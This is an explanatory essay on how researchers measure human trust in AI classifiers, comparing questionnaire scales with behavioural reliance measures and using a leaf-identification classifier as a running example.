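# Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree about whether explanations build trust in AI

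## Two ways to measure trust, and the puzzle they create

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. It learns from training data, which are past cases whose correct categories people have already recorded, and then categorises new ones. It might label an email as spam, predict that an applicant will repay a loan, or identify a leaf as hazel. Often a person sees the output as a recommendation and decides whether to follow it. Researchers call this person the end user, as distinct from the engineers who built the program, and most end users know little about how it works. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make such outputs understandable to people. Many of its researchers have hoped that explanations would make people trust the system more.

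The leaf used as a running example here comes from an experiment in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020). A person with no training in botany looks at a leaf and a classifier's label for it, "Hazel". The person could not name the leaf unaided and knows that the classifier is sometimes wrong. They can either follow the recommendation or not.

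People trusted machines too much or too little long before machine learning became common. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people do and do not rely on machines, describes both errors. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Since more trust would have helped the mills but not the ship, it is not enough to ask whether an explanation increases trust.

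### Four ways to explain "Hazel"

An example-based explanation shows cases from the training data. The person sees the new leaf beside known hazel leaves that resemble it, and perhaps some similar leaves from another species for contrast. They can use the explanation by comparing leaves, without knowing how the classifier works. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes examples suitable for end users. *Comparables XAI* (2026), which proposes a newer example-based method, also attributes the popularity of examples to how intuitive lay users find them.

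The other three formats work from the properties of the case. A leaf classifier may use measurements such as elongation and uniformity. A feature-based explanation shows how much each measurement counted for or against the label: low elongation strongly for "Hazel", say, and uniformity weakly against. A rule-based explanation gives a condition that the leaf satisfies: if elongation is below a certain value and uniformity above another, then hazel. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the label: had the leaf been somewhat more elongated, the classifier would have labelled it primrose. (These particular verdicts are invented; the measurements and species come from the leaf data.)

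Researchers have not studied the four types equally. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested all four in one experiment on loan applications and note that most earlier work had used feature-based explanations. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) also found that feature importance was the most common type, while examples appeared in 14 studies, rules in 10 and counterfactuals in 8. Many of those studies combined several types, so it is hard to attribute an effect to any one of them.

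### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent may be a machine or another person. The person with the leaf is uncertain because they cannot tell whether "Hazel" is right, and vulnerable because they will have made a mistake if they accept a wrong answer. Someone who recognised hazel on sight would not need to trust the answer. Reliance is following or using the advice, for whatever reason.

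Lee and See connect trust to behaviour through a framework by Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit. A person who has seen the classifier get most leaves right (belief) comes to expect help from it (attitude), means to take its advice on the next leaf (intention) and does so (behaviour). Circumstances can prevent the last step. Operators may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Their workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They warn against defining trust as behaviour because anyone who does so will mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence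 for effects of trust.

People can also rely on a system more than they trust it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students relied heavily on AI systems they did not much trust. One complaint was that AI is "terrible at math", but one reason for using it anyway was that nothing else was available at two in the morning. The students trusted human experts more but turned to them less because of social barriers to asking. Such interviews cannot show how common this gap is, but they show that it has ordinary causes. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) adds that people who trust a system may still do the task alone when the stakes are high, while time pressure or conformity may make people look trusting when they are not.

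Madsen and Gregor define trust more broadly, and Yang and colleagues adopt their definition. Under it, a person trusts a decision aid to the degree that they have confidence in what it recommends, decides or does, and are "willing to act" on it. Confidence is a state of mind, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask the person. Willingness to act shows in behaviour, so a researcher can measure it by presenting a recommendation and watching what the person does. Researchers who measure only one of these can still fairly say they are studying trust.

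Lee and See would object to the second half, because they treat willingness as an intention, which comes one step after the attitude. The first half is also imprecise, because Yang and colleagues had users rate how they felt about their own decision to follow or reject the label. A person who firmly rejects "Hazel" will score high on that rating while having no confidence in the classifier's answer.

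### Asking people and watching them

Explicit trust is trust as people report it, on a questionnaire or a rating scale. Some papers call it perceived, reported or attitudinal trust. Implicit trust is trust that researchers infer from what people do with the advice, and it is also called behavioural, observed or demonstrated trust. Implicit trust in this sense can be conscious, although psychologists also use "implicit" for attitudes that people hold without being aware of them. Someone who studies the leaf for a minute and then deliberately follows the recommendation has shown implicit trust, because the choice implies it.

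Researchers regularly use both kinds of measurement. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. Some of the researchers had measured trust by questionnaire, while others had observed it, for instance through the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the system's advice. The effects of explanations on trust were mixed.

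The results may be mixed partly because the studies measured different things. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) supports this by comparing two experiments. Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction. Heatmaps and examples raised that percentage. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions and measured trust with a survey scale, and found that explanations made no difference. The first experiment measured behaviour and the second measured an attitude, so the results don't necessarily conflict, even though both studies call what they measured "trust".

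Scharowski and colleagues conclude that researchers should use scales to measure trust and behaviour to measure reliance, and ideally measure both. Researchers who use only a questionnaire may wrongly assume that people will use the system, while those who measure only behaviour may wrongly assume that people trust it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), an experiment on counterfactual explanations, measures only reliance, under the name "demonstrated trust", on the grounds that self-report scales are unreliable, open to bias and easy to misread. These criticisms have some force, but they are reasons to write better questionnaires or to study reliance for its own sake, not to treat reliance as an attitude.

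The two instruments also tend to measure trust in different things. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), an early and influential paper on explaining classifiers, distinguishes trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting the model as a whole. A questionnaire at the end of a session usually asks about the whole system, while each decision to follow or reject a prediction concerns one leaf, so a person can think well of the classifier and still not believe that a particular leaf is hazel.

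### When trust is appropriate

Whether following the advice is a good idea depends on whether the advice is right. For a single recommendation there are four possible outcomes:

| | The leaf is hazel | The leaf is not hazel |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows "Hazel" | Appropriate trust | Overtrust |
| The person rejects "Hazel" | Undertrust | Appropriate trust |

Yang and colleagues use these definitions. When discussing only behaviour, many authors prefer the terms appropriate reliance, overreliance and underreliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that researchers still do not agree on how to measure it.

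An invented example shows why it needs a measure of its own. Suppose the classifier labels 100 leaves and gets 70 right. A person who follows every label makes 70 good decisions and overtrusts 30 times. Another person knows that the classifier is right about 70 per cent of the time, so follows 70 per cent of its labels, chosen at random. On average, this person follows 49 correct labels and 21 wrong ones, and rejects 21 correct labels and 9 wrong ones. That makes 58 good decisions, 12 fewer than the first person made, even though the rate of following matches the classifier's accuracy. To do better than 70, a person needs some way to tell which labels are wrong. An explanation might provide that, and the person could then make better decisions while following the classifier less often.

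Lee and See use "overtrust" a little differently, to mean an attitude that exceeds what the system can do. They call the match between attitude and capability "calibration". Someone whose opinion of the leaf classifier is perfectly calibrated still overtrusts it, by the table's definition, whenever they accept a wrong label.

### Propensity to trust, and the puzzle

People differ in their propensity to trust, which is a stable tendency to trust technology, or people, in general. Researchers measure it by questionnaire at the start of a study, before the system or its explanations can affect it. Lee and See expect it to matter most when a situation is ambiguous and the person has only general expectations to go on, and to matter less as the person gains experience.

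Schlicker and colleagues propose that each person becomes willing to trust when perceived trustworthiness reaches a certain threshold, and that a high propensity to trust lowers this threshold. A second threshold, which depends on the stakes, determines whether the person then acts. If the model is right, propensity affects the attitude directly and behaviour only indirectly. The model is still theoretical, but it gives some reason to expect propensity to predict questionnaire answers better than behaviour.

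The puzzle is that explanations had little effect on behaviour in one experiment and a large effect in another. *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (2021), a virtual-reality study of an assistant for public transport users, found that explanations raised explicit trust and that propensity predicted it, but found neither effect for implicit trust. In the leaf experiment, Yang and colleagues found that explanations greatly improved how people used the classifier's recommendations, while propensity had no clear effect. However, the transport study tested whether explanations increase trust, while Yang and colleagues tested whether explanations make trust more appropriate, and they counted rejecting a wrong "Hazel" as a success.

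## What trust questionnaires record

To measure explicit trust, researchers usually wait until a person has finished working with the classifier and then ask them to rate a series of statements about it. For example, the person rates "I am confident in the system" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). This statement comes from a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) reviewed 30 ways of measuring trust in machines and found that researchers use this scale more than any other published questionnaire.

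### From answers to a score

Seven of the 12 items express trust. The other five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers who want a single score first reverse the distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all 12 numbers. Someone who answers 5 to every trust item and 2 to every distrust item scores (7 × 5 + 5 × 6) ÷ 12, or about 5.4.

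The average can mislead when some items don't suit the system. For example, few people would suspect a leaf classifier of deceiving them. If a user answers "not at all" to the five distrust items because they hardly apply, reverse scoring turns each answer into a 7, as if the user trusted the classifier completely. Someone who answers "not at all" to all 12 items, and so reports no confidence in the system, still averages 3.5, close to the midpoint of 4.

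The trust item about how familiar a person is with the system also fits poorly. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found that answers to it correlated at only 0.33 to 0.39 with the total score, while for the confidence item the correlation was 0.83 to 0.93. This is unsurprising, since a person can know a classifier well and distrust it for that reason.

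Timing also affects what a questionnaire records. Answering twelve statements interrupts a task, so researchers typically present them after a block of cases or at the end, and participants then rate the whole session from memory. A single question is short enough to repeat after every case. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most commonly measure trust with questions they wrote themselves, often just one asking how much the person trusts the system. A few researchers ask only whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the previous question.

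Sometimes the people answering a trust questionnaire have not used the system they are rating. McGrath and colleagues had people read a short story, for example about an AI assistant that recommended a good or a bad phone plan. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car. This is a reasonable way to test a questionnaire on many people, but the answers record impressions of someone else's experience with the system.

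### What the items are about

Madsen and Gregor, whose definition of trust Yang and colleagues adopted, also wrote a questionnaire, the Human-Computer Trust scale, starting from factors that experienced computer users connected with trust. Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire draws on Lee and See's theory instead. In *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)*, Wischnewski, Doebler and Krämer (2025) built a newer questionnaire by narrowing down 57 candidate items from theory and existing scales. McGrath and colleagues made the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS) from the three best-performing items of the Jian scale.

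| Instrument | Items | Answer scale | What the items cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | 1–7 | Trust (7 items), distrust (5 items) |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | 1–12 | Reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith, personal attachment |
| Körber | 19 | 1–5 | Reliability and competence, understandability and predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, propensity to trust, trust |
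| TAIS | 30 | 1–5 | Ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness, vigilance, global trust |
| S-TIAS | 3 | 1–7 | Confidence, reliability, trust |
| Single-item rating | 1 | Varies | Usually trust in the system as a whole |

The understandability items are a problem for research on explanations. Five of Madsen and Gregor's 25 items concern whether the person understands the system, which is what an explanation is meant to improve. If an explanation raises the answers to those five items by 2 points each and changes nothing else, the overall average rises by 0.4. A researcher who reports only the average will conclude that the explanation increased trust, even though the person may be no more confident that the leaf is hazel. The transparency items in the TAIS could have the same effect, but the S-TIAS has no such items. Two research teams could therefore test the same explanation and disagree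 only because they chose different questionnaires.

Körber's questionnaire has a similar problem, because three of its 19 items measure propensity to trust. Some researchers average all 19 items into an overall trust score. If they then correlate that score with propensity to trust, they are partly correlating propensity with itself. Scoring the propensity items separately avoids this.

Many items also concern the system more than the person's attitude to it, such as whether a classifier is reliable. Kohn and colleagues class such judgements as perceived trustworthiness, which comes before trust. Someone can judge a classifier reliable and still feel uneasy about depending on it. Kohn and colleagues say the Jian scale, Madsen and Gregor's scale and Körber's scale all mix perceived trustworthiness with trust.

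There are also gaps in the reported testing of some scales. Körber began with 57 items, dropped 40, then added two, for a total of 19. Expert reviewers note in *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human–robot interaction research, that Körber added the two items after the whole analysis, so the checks do not cover them. The database's review of the Jian scale is more critical. It notes that Jian and colleagues tested single words, then published statements without reporting how they got from one to the other. They also reported no test of validity, or whether the scale measures what it should, so later researchers have had to supply that evidence.

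### What a reliability of 0.7 means

Internal reliability is the consistency of a person's answers to items that are supposed to measure the same thing. If people who agree that the classifier is dependable also tend to agree that they can trust it, the two items are consistent. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, explain the usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha. It is calculated by dividing the items into two halves, working out how reliably the half-scores agree, and averaging the result over every possible division. An alpha of 0.7 means, roughly, that 70 per cent of the variation in scores comes from whatever the items have in common, and the rest from chance and peculiarities of single items.

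Razin and Feigh want at least 0.7 from an experimental scale and 0.8 from an established one. They also set a ceiling of 0.95, or even 0.9, because a very high alpha suggests that the items repeat each other. When all items vary equally, alpha depends on only two things, the number of items *k* and their average correlation *r*:

α = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the average correlation between a questionnaire's items is 0.2, Cronbach's alpha is 0.43 with three items, 0.75 with 12 and 0.86 with 25. A long questionnaire can therefore look reliable even though its items are only weakly related.

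The S-TIAS has the opposite problem. McGrath and colleagues report an alpha of 0.97 for its three items, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.92, well above the 0.15 to 0.50 that Razin and Feigh recommend. People seem to have answered nearly the same question three times. The experiment probably explains part of this, because half of the participants read about a good assistant and half about a bad one, so all three answers rose or fell together. The redundancy does little harm if a researcher wants a quick measure of general trust, but it means the scale covers very little else.

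A scale can be highly reliable without measuring trust, since people could answer questions about a system's appearance just as consistently. When reliability is low, noise in the score weakens its correlation with everything else, including behaviour, although researchers can correct for this. If the scale has only one item, they cannot calculate its internal reliability from one sitting.

### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

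Reversing the distrust answers makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Researchers can test this with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose answers vary together and estimates how many underlying quantities, or factors, would explain the pattern. Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust and concluded that they were opposite ends of a single dimension.

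Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and one of the two systems performed badly. In the bad versions, the chatbot said the sky was brown and the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. People filled in the Jian scale after each video. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, a much weaker relationship than Jian and colleagues had found.

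A model with a single factor fitted the answers poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted clearly better, but still not especially well. On one common index of fit, where 0.95 or more is good, the single-factor model scored 0.887 and the two-factor model 0.952. On another, where good models score below 0.06, the single-factor model scored 0.157 and the two-factor model 0.103.

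Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust as separate scores and never combine them. Two invented users illustrate the problem with combining them. One has watched the leaf classifier identify some species very well and others very badly, and answers 6 to every trust item and every distrust item. The other has barely seen it work, and answers 3 to the trust items and 2 to the distrust items. Their combined scores are almost the same, 4.33 and 4.25, though the first user has strong, well-informed reservations and the second has hardly any opinion.

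McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they still consider a single average acceptable because an alpha of 0.94 suggests that all 12 items measure something similar. This argument is weak because, as Razin and Feigh point out, alpha assumes that a scale has one factor, so a high value cannot establish that it does.

The case for two separate attitudes isn't settled either. Both teams acknowledge that the wording could have created the second factor, since people sometimes misread or skip over negative statements. Scharowski and colleagues reply that trust and distrust also relate differently to emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and if distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two correlations would be the same size. But people who habitually pick high numbers would produce this pattern too. Reporting the scores separately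 is safer whatever the explanation, because anyone can combine them later.

In the same experiment, people also filled in a scale of situational trust, meaning trust in a system under particular circumstances. Their scores correlated at 0.85 with the trust items of the Jian scale, so people's reactions rank very similarly on the two questionnaires, at least when the data include both excellent and terrible systems. Wischnewski and her co-authors built a similar overlap into the TAIS. In an earlier analysis, Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues (2024) found one global trust factor alongside five specific ones, and the global factor accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of the variation in the total score.

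### Rating one prediction at a time

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 lay users in the UK about single predictions as well as the whole system. Each person looked at 15 images of skin lesions, each shown with a classifier's output: a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the prediction. For every case, the person used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. They also filled in the TAIS before the first case and after the last. All the measures were self-reports, and nobody had to accept or reject a prediction, so the experiment cannot show what people would have done.

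Ventura and colleagues varied what people learned beforehand. One group saw no examples of the classifier's output. Three others saw two examples each: both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that blurring an image, rotating it or changing its brightness could change the prediction considerably, even though the lesion was the same. Independently of this, each person received one of five packages of cases, which differed in how often and how the classifier went wrong.

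Learning about the limitation did not make people more suspicious. Those who learned about it gave the predictions an average rating of 73, with trust and trustworthiness combined, compared with 67 in the group that saw no examples. They also estimated the predictions' accuracy about 6 points higher. On the TAIS, the difference between these groups was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for people's existing characteristics, such as propensity to trust.

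The disclosure can't be credited with the whole 6 points, because the two groups also differed in whether they saw examples. People who saw the same kind of examples without the warning are a better comparison. They averaged about 71, and the 2-point difference was not statistically significant. Frankness about limitations may reassure people a little, or any extra information may have that effect.

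The researchers were more interested in calibration, which they measured as the distance between a person's rating and a benchmark of the classifier's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases that person saw. Disclosure made a statistically significant difference, again compared with no examples, for three of six benchmarks when people rated trust and for four of six when they estimated accuracy. It made no reliable difference to calibration on the TAIS. The case packages mattered far more, as these shares of the variation show:

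| | Share due to case package | Further share due to prior information |
|---|---|---|
| TAIS score | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Trust ratings of single cases | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy estimates | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Calibration of TAIS score | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Calibration of trust ratings | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Calibration of accuracy estimates | 33.1% | 3.1% |

Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how good the predictions in their package were, but the calibration figures are poor evidence for this. Most of the benchmarks come from the package itself, so if everyone had rated every prediction at 70 without looking, their distance from the benchmark would still have varied from package to package. The raw ratings are better evidence, and they depended only slightly more on the cases people saw than on what people had learned beforehand. A trust rating of 70 is also not an estimate of 70 per cent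 accuracy, so it can't be right or wrong in the way such an estimate can. The same is true of a TAIS score that a researcher has converted to the same range.

People hardly distinguished between the three sliders. Trust correlated at 0.93 with trustworthiness and 0.87 with estimated accuracy, and trustworthiness correlated at 0.91 with estimated accuracy. The researchers therefore combined trust and trustworthiness. Users evidently treated all three sliders as questions about how good the prediction was, although theorists have good reasons to separate a person's attitude from the qualities of a system. The chance of a bonus for the best accuracy estimates may have encouraged users to answer this way.

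Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases. The average TAIS score barely changed, from 3.93 before the task to 3.89 after it. This is not very surprising, because participants never learned the true diagnoses, so they could judge whether a prediction looked plausible but not check whether it was right. The result is therefore weak evidence about users who do get feedback.

### What a score is good for

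Questionnaire scores can be used to compare attitudes. If two groups answer the same items at the same point in a session and the group given explanations scores higher, its members report a better opinion of the system. Before calling this an increase in trust, a researcher should also check that the difference does not come mainly from items about understanding. Even then, the score does not measure reliance. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) notes that scores on the Jian scale and the S-TIAS describe beliefs and judgements and are not direct evidence that a person can complete a task correctly.

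These attitudes are still worth measuring. Someone deciding whether to install a plant-identification app has no recommendations to accept or reject yet, and may have little to go on beyond a general impression. McGrath and colleagues found that this impression was closely related to whether people intended to use a system. In one of their experiments, demographic details, propensity to trust and the assistant's performance together explained 63 per cent of the variation in intentions, and adding the S-TIAS score raised this to 85 per cent. This result probably overstates the link between trust and intentions, because participants had only read about the assistant, stated their intentions immediately after rating their trust, and may have wanted to sound consistent. McGrath and colleagues call for studies of actual behaviour.

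## How behaviour is turned into a trust score

To measure trust from behaviour, a researcher shows people a series of leaves with the classifier's labels, counts how often they go along with a label, and divides by the number of chances they had to do so. Researchers differ in what they count and what they divide by, so the same behaviour can produce very different scores.

### The measures and what they require

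| Measure | Formula | What the study must include |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that equal the advice ÷ all cases | One answer per case |
| Match rate | First answers that equal the advice ÷ all cases | An answer before the advice appears |
| Switch rate | Changes to the system's answer ÷ initial disagreements | Answers before and after the advice |
| Delegation rate | Cases the person hands over ÷ all cases | The option to hand over a case without seeing the system's answer |
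| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | Numerical estimates before and after the advice |
| Overtrust | Cases of following wrong advice ÷ all cases | One decision per case, and the correct answers |
| Undertrust | Cases of rejecting correct advice ÷ all cases | One decision per case, and the correct answers |

Some of these measures work with a one-step design. In the leaf experiment, Yang and colleagues showed each leaf and its label together and asked whether the person would follow the recommendation. Match and switch rates need a two-step design, in which the person names the leaf unaided, then sees the label and gives a final answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-step design for at least some decisions. Committing to a first answer may change how people treat the advice, so one study, discussed later,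 compares the two designs.

Measuring overtrust and undertrust also requires a task with known answers. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. Researchers can observe whether people follow advice on such questions, but they can't determine whether people were right to follow it.

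Weight of advice is for numbers. Suppose a person guesses that a tree is 10 metres tall, the system's estimate is 20 metres, and the person settles on 15. They have moved 5 of the 10 metres towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that they ignored the advice and 1 that they adopted it. If the first guess already equals the advice, there is no score. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would give this person a 2.)

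Delegation is a different kind of decision because the person hands over the leaf before seeing any label. They have no prediction to judge, so their choice depends on what they think of the system in general and how hard the case looks. In this respect, delegation is closer than the other behavioural measures to what people are asked about in a questionnaire. An experiment with mushrooms, also discussed later, measured delegation.

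### Two users with the same agreement rate

Two invented users each see 20 cases and end up agreeing with the system on 17 of them:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that match the advice | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Switches after disagreeing | 1 of 4 (25%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Final agreement | 17 of 20 (85%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |

User A mostly had the same opinion as the system already and usually kept to their own answer when they did not. User B changed their mind nine times. As long as nobody abandons an answer that the system shares, the three rates are related like this:

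agreement rate = match rate + (1 − match rate) × switch rate

For A, that is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85, and for B it is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85. A researcher with a one-step design would see only the final 0.85 for each and might conclude that A and B trust the system equally.

People can also agree with a system often without relying on it. In a task with two possible answers, someone who ignores the advice and tosses a coin will agree with it about half the time. A control group that works without advice shows how often people would have matched the system anyway, but only on average, so it can't show which individuals relied on the advice.

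In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's level of reliance as the switch rate, which is the probability that the person chooses the system's answer when it differs from their own. They argue that reliance has no meaning when the two answers are the same.

The switch rate can be very noisy, though. User A disagreed with the system only four times, so one more switch would have doubled the rate from 25% to 50%. The more often a person's own answers match the system's, the less a researcher can learn about their reliance from a fixed number of cases.

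### Willingness to follow, and the ability to tell right from wrong

Neither the agreement rate nor the switch rate takes account of whether the advice was correct. Overtrust and undertrust do, but they still mix a person's general willingness to follow advice with their ability to tell good advice from bad.

In the leaf experiment, the classifier was right on 20 of the 27 main cases in each condition. Someone who followed every label without looking at the leaves would score 20 ÷ 27, or 74%, for appropriate trust, with 26% overtrust and no undertrust. A participant can therefore get a score that might look good without judging whether any label is correct.

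Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, keeps willingness and discernment apart. It uses two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of correct recommendations that the person follows, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of wrong recommendations that they follow. From these come a measure of discernment, called sensitivity or *d′*, and a measure of willingness, called the criterion or *c*:

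*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. If a person follows right and wrong advice equally often, *d′* is zero. *c* is negative if they tend to accept advice and positive if they tend to reject it.

Two more invented users, who can tell some of the wrong labels from the right ones, show why the distinction matters:

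| | Follows everything | Discerning and willing | Discerning and cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels followed | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Wrong labels followed | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Appropriate trust | 74% | 78% | 70% |
| Overtrust | 26% | 7% | 4% |
| Undertrust | 0% | 15% | 26% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | None | 1.41 | 1.45 |
| Criterion (*c*) | Accepts everything | −0.14 | 0.34 |

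The two discerning users are about equally good at spotting wrong labels. However, the cautious one scores lower on appropriate trust than the person who followed every label, because most labels were correct and the cautious user rejected too many of them.

The person who follows everything has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and *z* is infinite at 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, describes the usual correction, which adds half a case to each count and one to each total. With 20 correct labels and 7 wrong ones, the correction gives this person a *d′* of about 0.45, although the true value is zero. Comparing the two rates directly is safer in such cases.

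*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own answers differed from the system's, they adopted the system's answer on average 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages correspond to a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, so people were slightly discerning and strongly reluctant to change their minds.

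Their reluctance to switch kept overtrust low, but it did not lead to good decisions. The system was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements, so people who always switched to its answer would have been right 21 times. The people in these datasets were right only 17 or 18 times. An explanation that only made them more willing to switch would have improved their decisions without making them any better at telling when the system was right.

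Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice that draws on several types of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. In one comparison, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against taking the improvement as evidence that explanations helped people recognise errors.

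How willing a person should be to accept the system's advice depends on the situation. Berger and colleagues show that leaning towards acceptance generally helps a person who is less accurate than the system but can hurt one who is more accurate. It also depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes overreliance as a criterion that is "too lenient for the stakes". Accepting one wrong label in ten may be fine for a leaf collection but not for deciding which plants to eat.

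### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments. Ten experiments took what they call the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. One more invented person is enough to show how these differ. The person has to decide whether each of 100 leaves is hazel or not, and the classifier is right about 70 of them:

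| Classifier | Person's first answer | Leaves | Final answer agrees with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |

**The traditional view** uses the same four outcomes as Yang and colleagues and leaves out the first answer. This person overrelies on the AI for 15 leaves, underrelies on it for 18 and relies on it appropriately for the other 67.

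Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this groups people whom the advice misled with people who would have made the same mistake alone. In the example, the person had given the wrong answer on 10 of the 15 leaves before seeing the classifier's answer.

**The appropriateness view**, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed instead, counts only disagreements. It has two scores:

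- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was correct
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was correct and the advice was wrong

The person's RAIR is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%, and their RSR is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. The 50 leaves on which the person agreed with the classifier from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whether the person was relying on the classifier or on their own judgement.

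An RSR means little without the RAIR, since someone who never changes their mind has an RSR of 100%. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and about half of these people saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier. Without these explanations, the RSR was 71.9%, meaning that people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. The RAIR was 29.6%, meaning that they switched to correct advice about as often, so they could hardly tell correct advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues nonetheless took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

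With explanations, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR was 69.5%, so people switched to correct advice about 8 points more often than to wrong advice. Chance could account for much of this apparent improvement in discernment, because each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. Each person judged only 16 reviews, with correct advice on eight. People's first answers were wrong a little less than half the time, so an individual's RAIR typically rested on about four cases. Questionnaire ratings of trust hardly differed, at 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them.

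**The dominance view** comes from Cabitza and colleagues, who wanted to measure how far a technology sways people for better or worse. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out its two formulas, which use odds instead of percentages. With *N* for the total number of cases, they are:

- Detrimental algorithmic aversion = [*a* ÷ (*N* − *a*)] ÷ [*b* ÷ (*N* − *b*)], where *a* is the number of wrong first answers that the person kept despite correct advice, and *b* the number that they corrected
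- Automation bias = [*d* ÷ (*N* − *d*)] ÷ [*e* ÷ (*N* − *e*)], where *d* is the number of correct first answers that the person gave up for wrong advice, and *e* the number that they kept

In the example, *a* is 18, *b* is 12, *d* is 5 and *e* is 15. Aversion is therefore about 1.6, and a value above 1 means the person resisted correct advice more often than they accepted it. Automation bias is about 0.3, so they rarely accepted wrong advice. A drawback of these scores is that *N* includes the cases of initial agreement. Removing those 50 leaves would raise aversion to about 1.8, even though the person handled every disagreement the same way.

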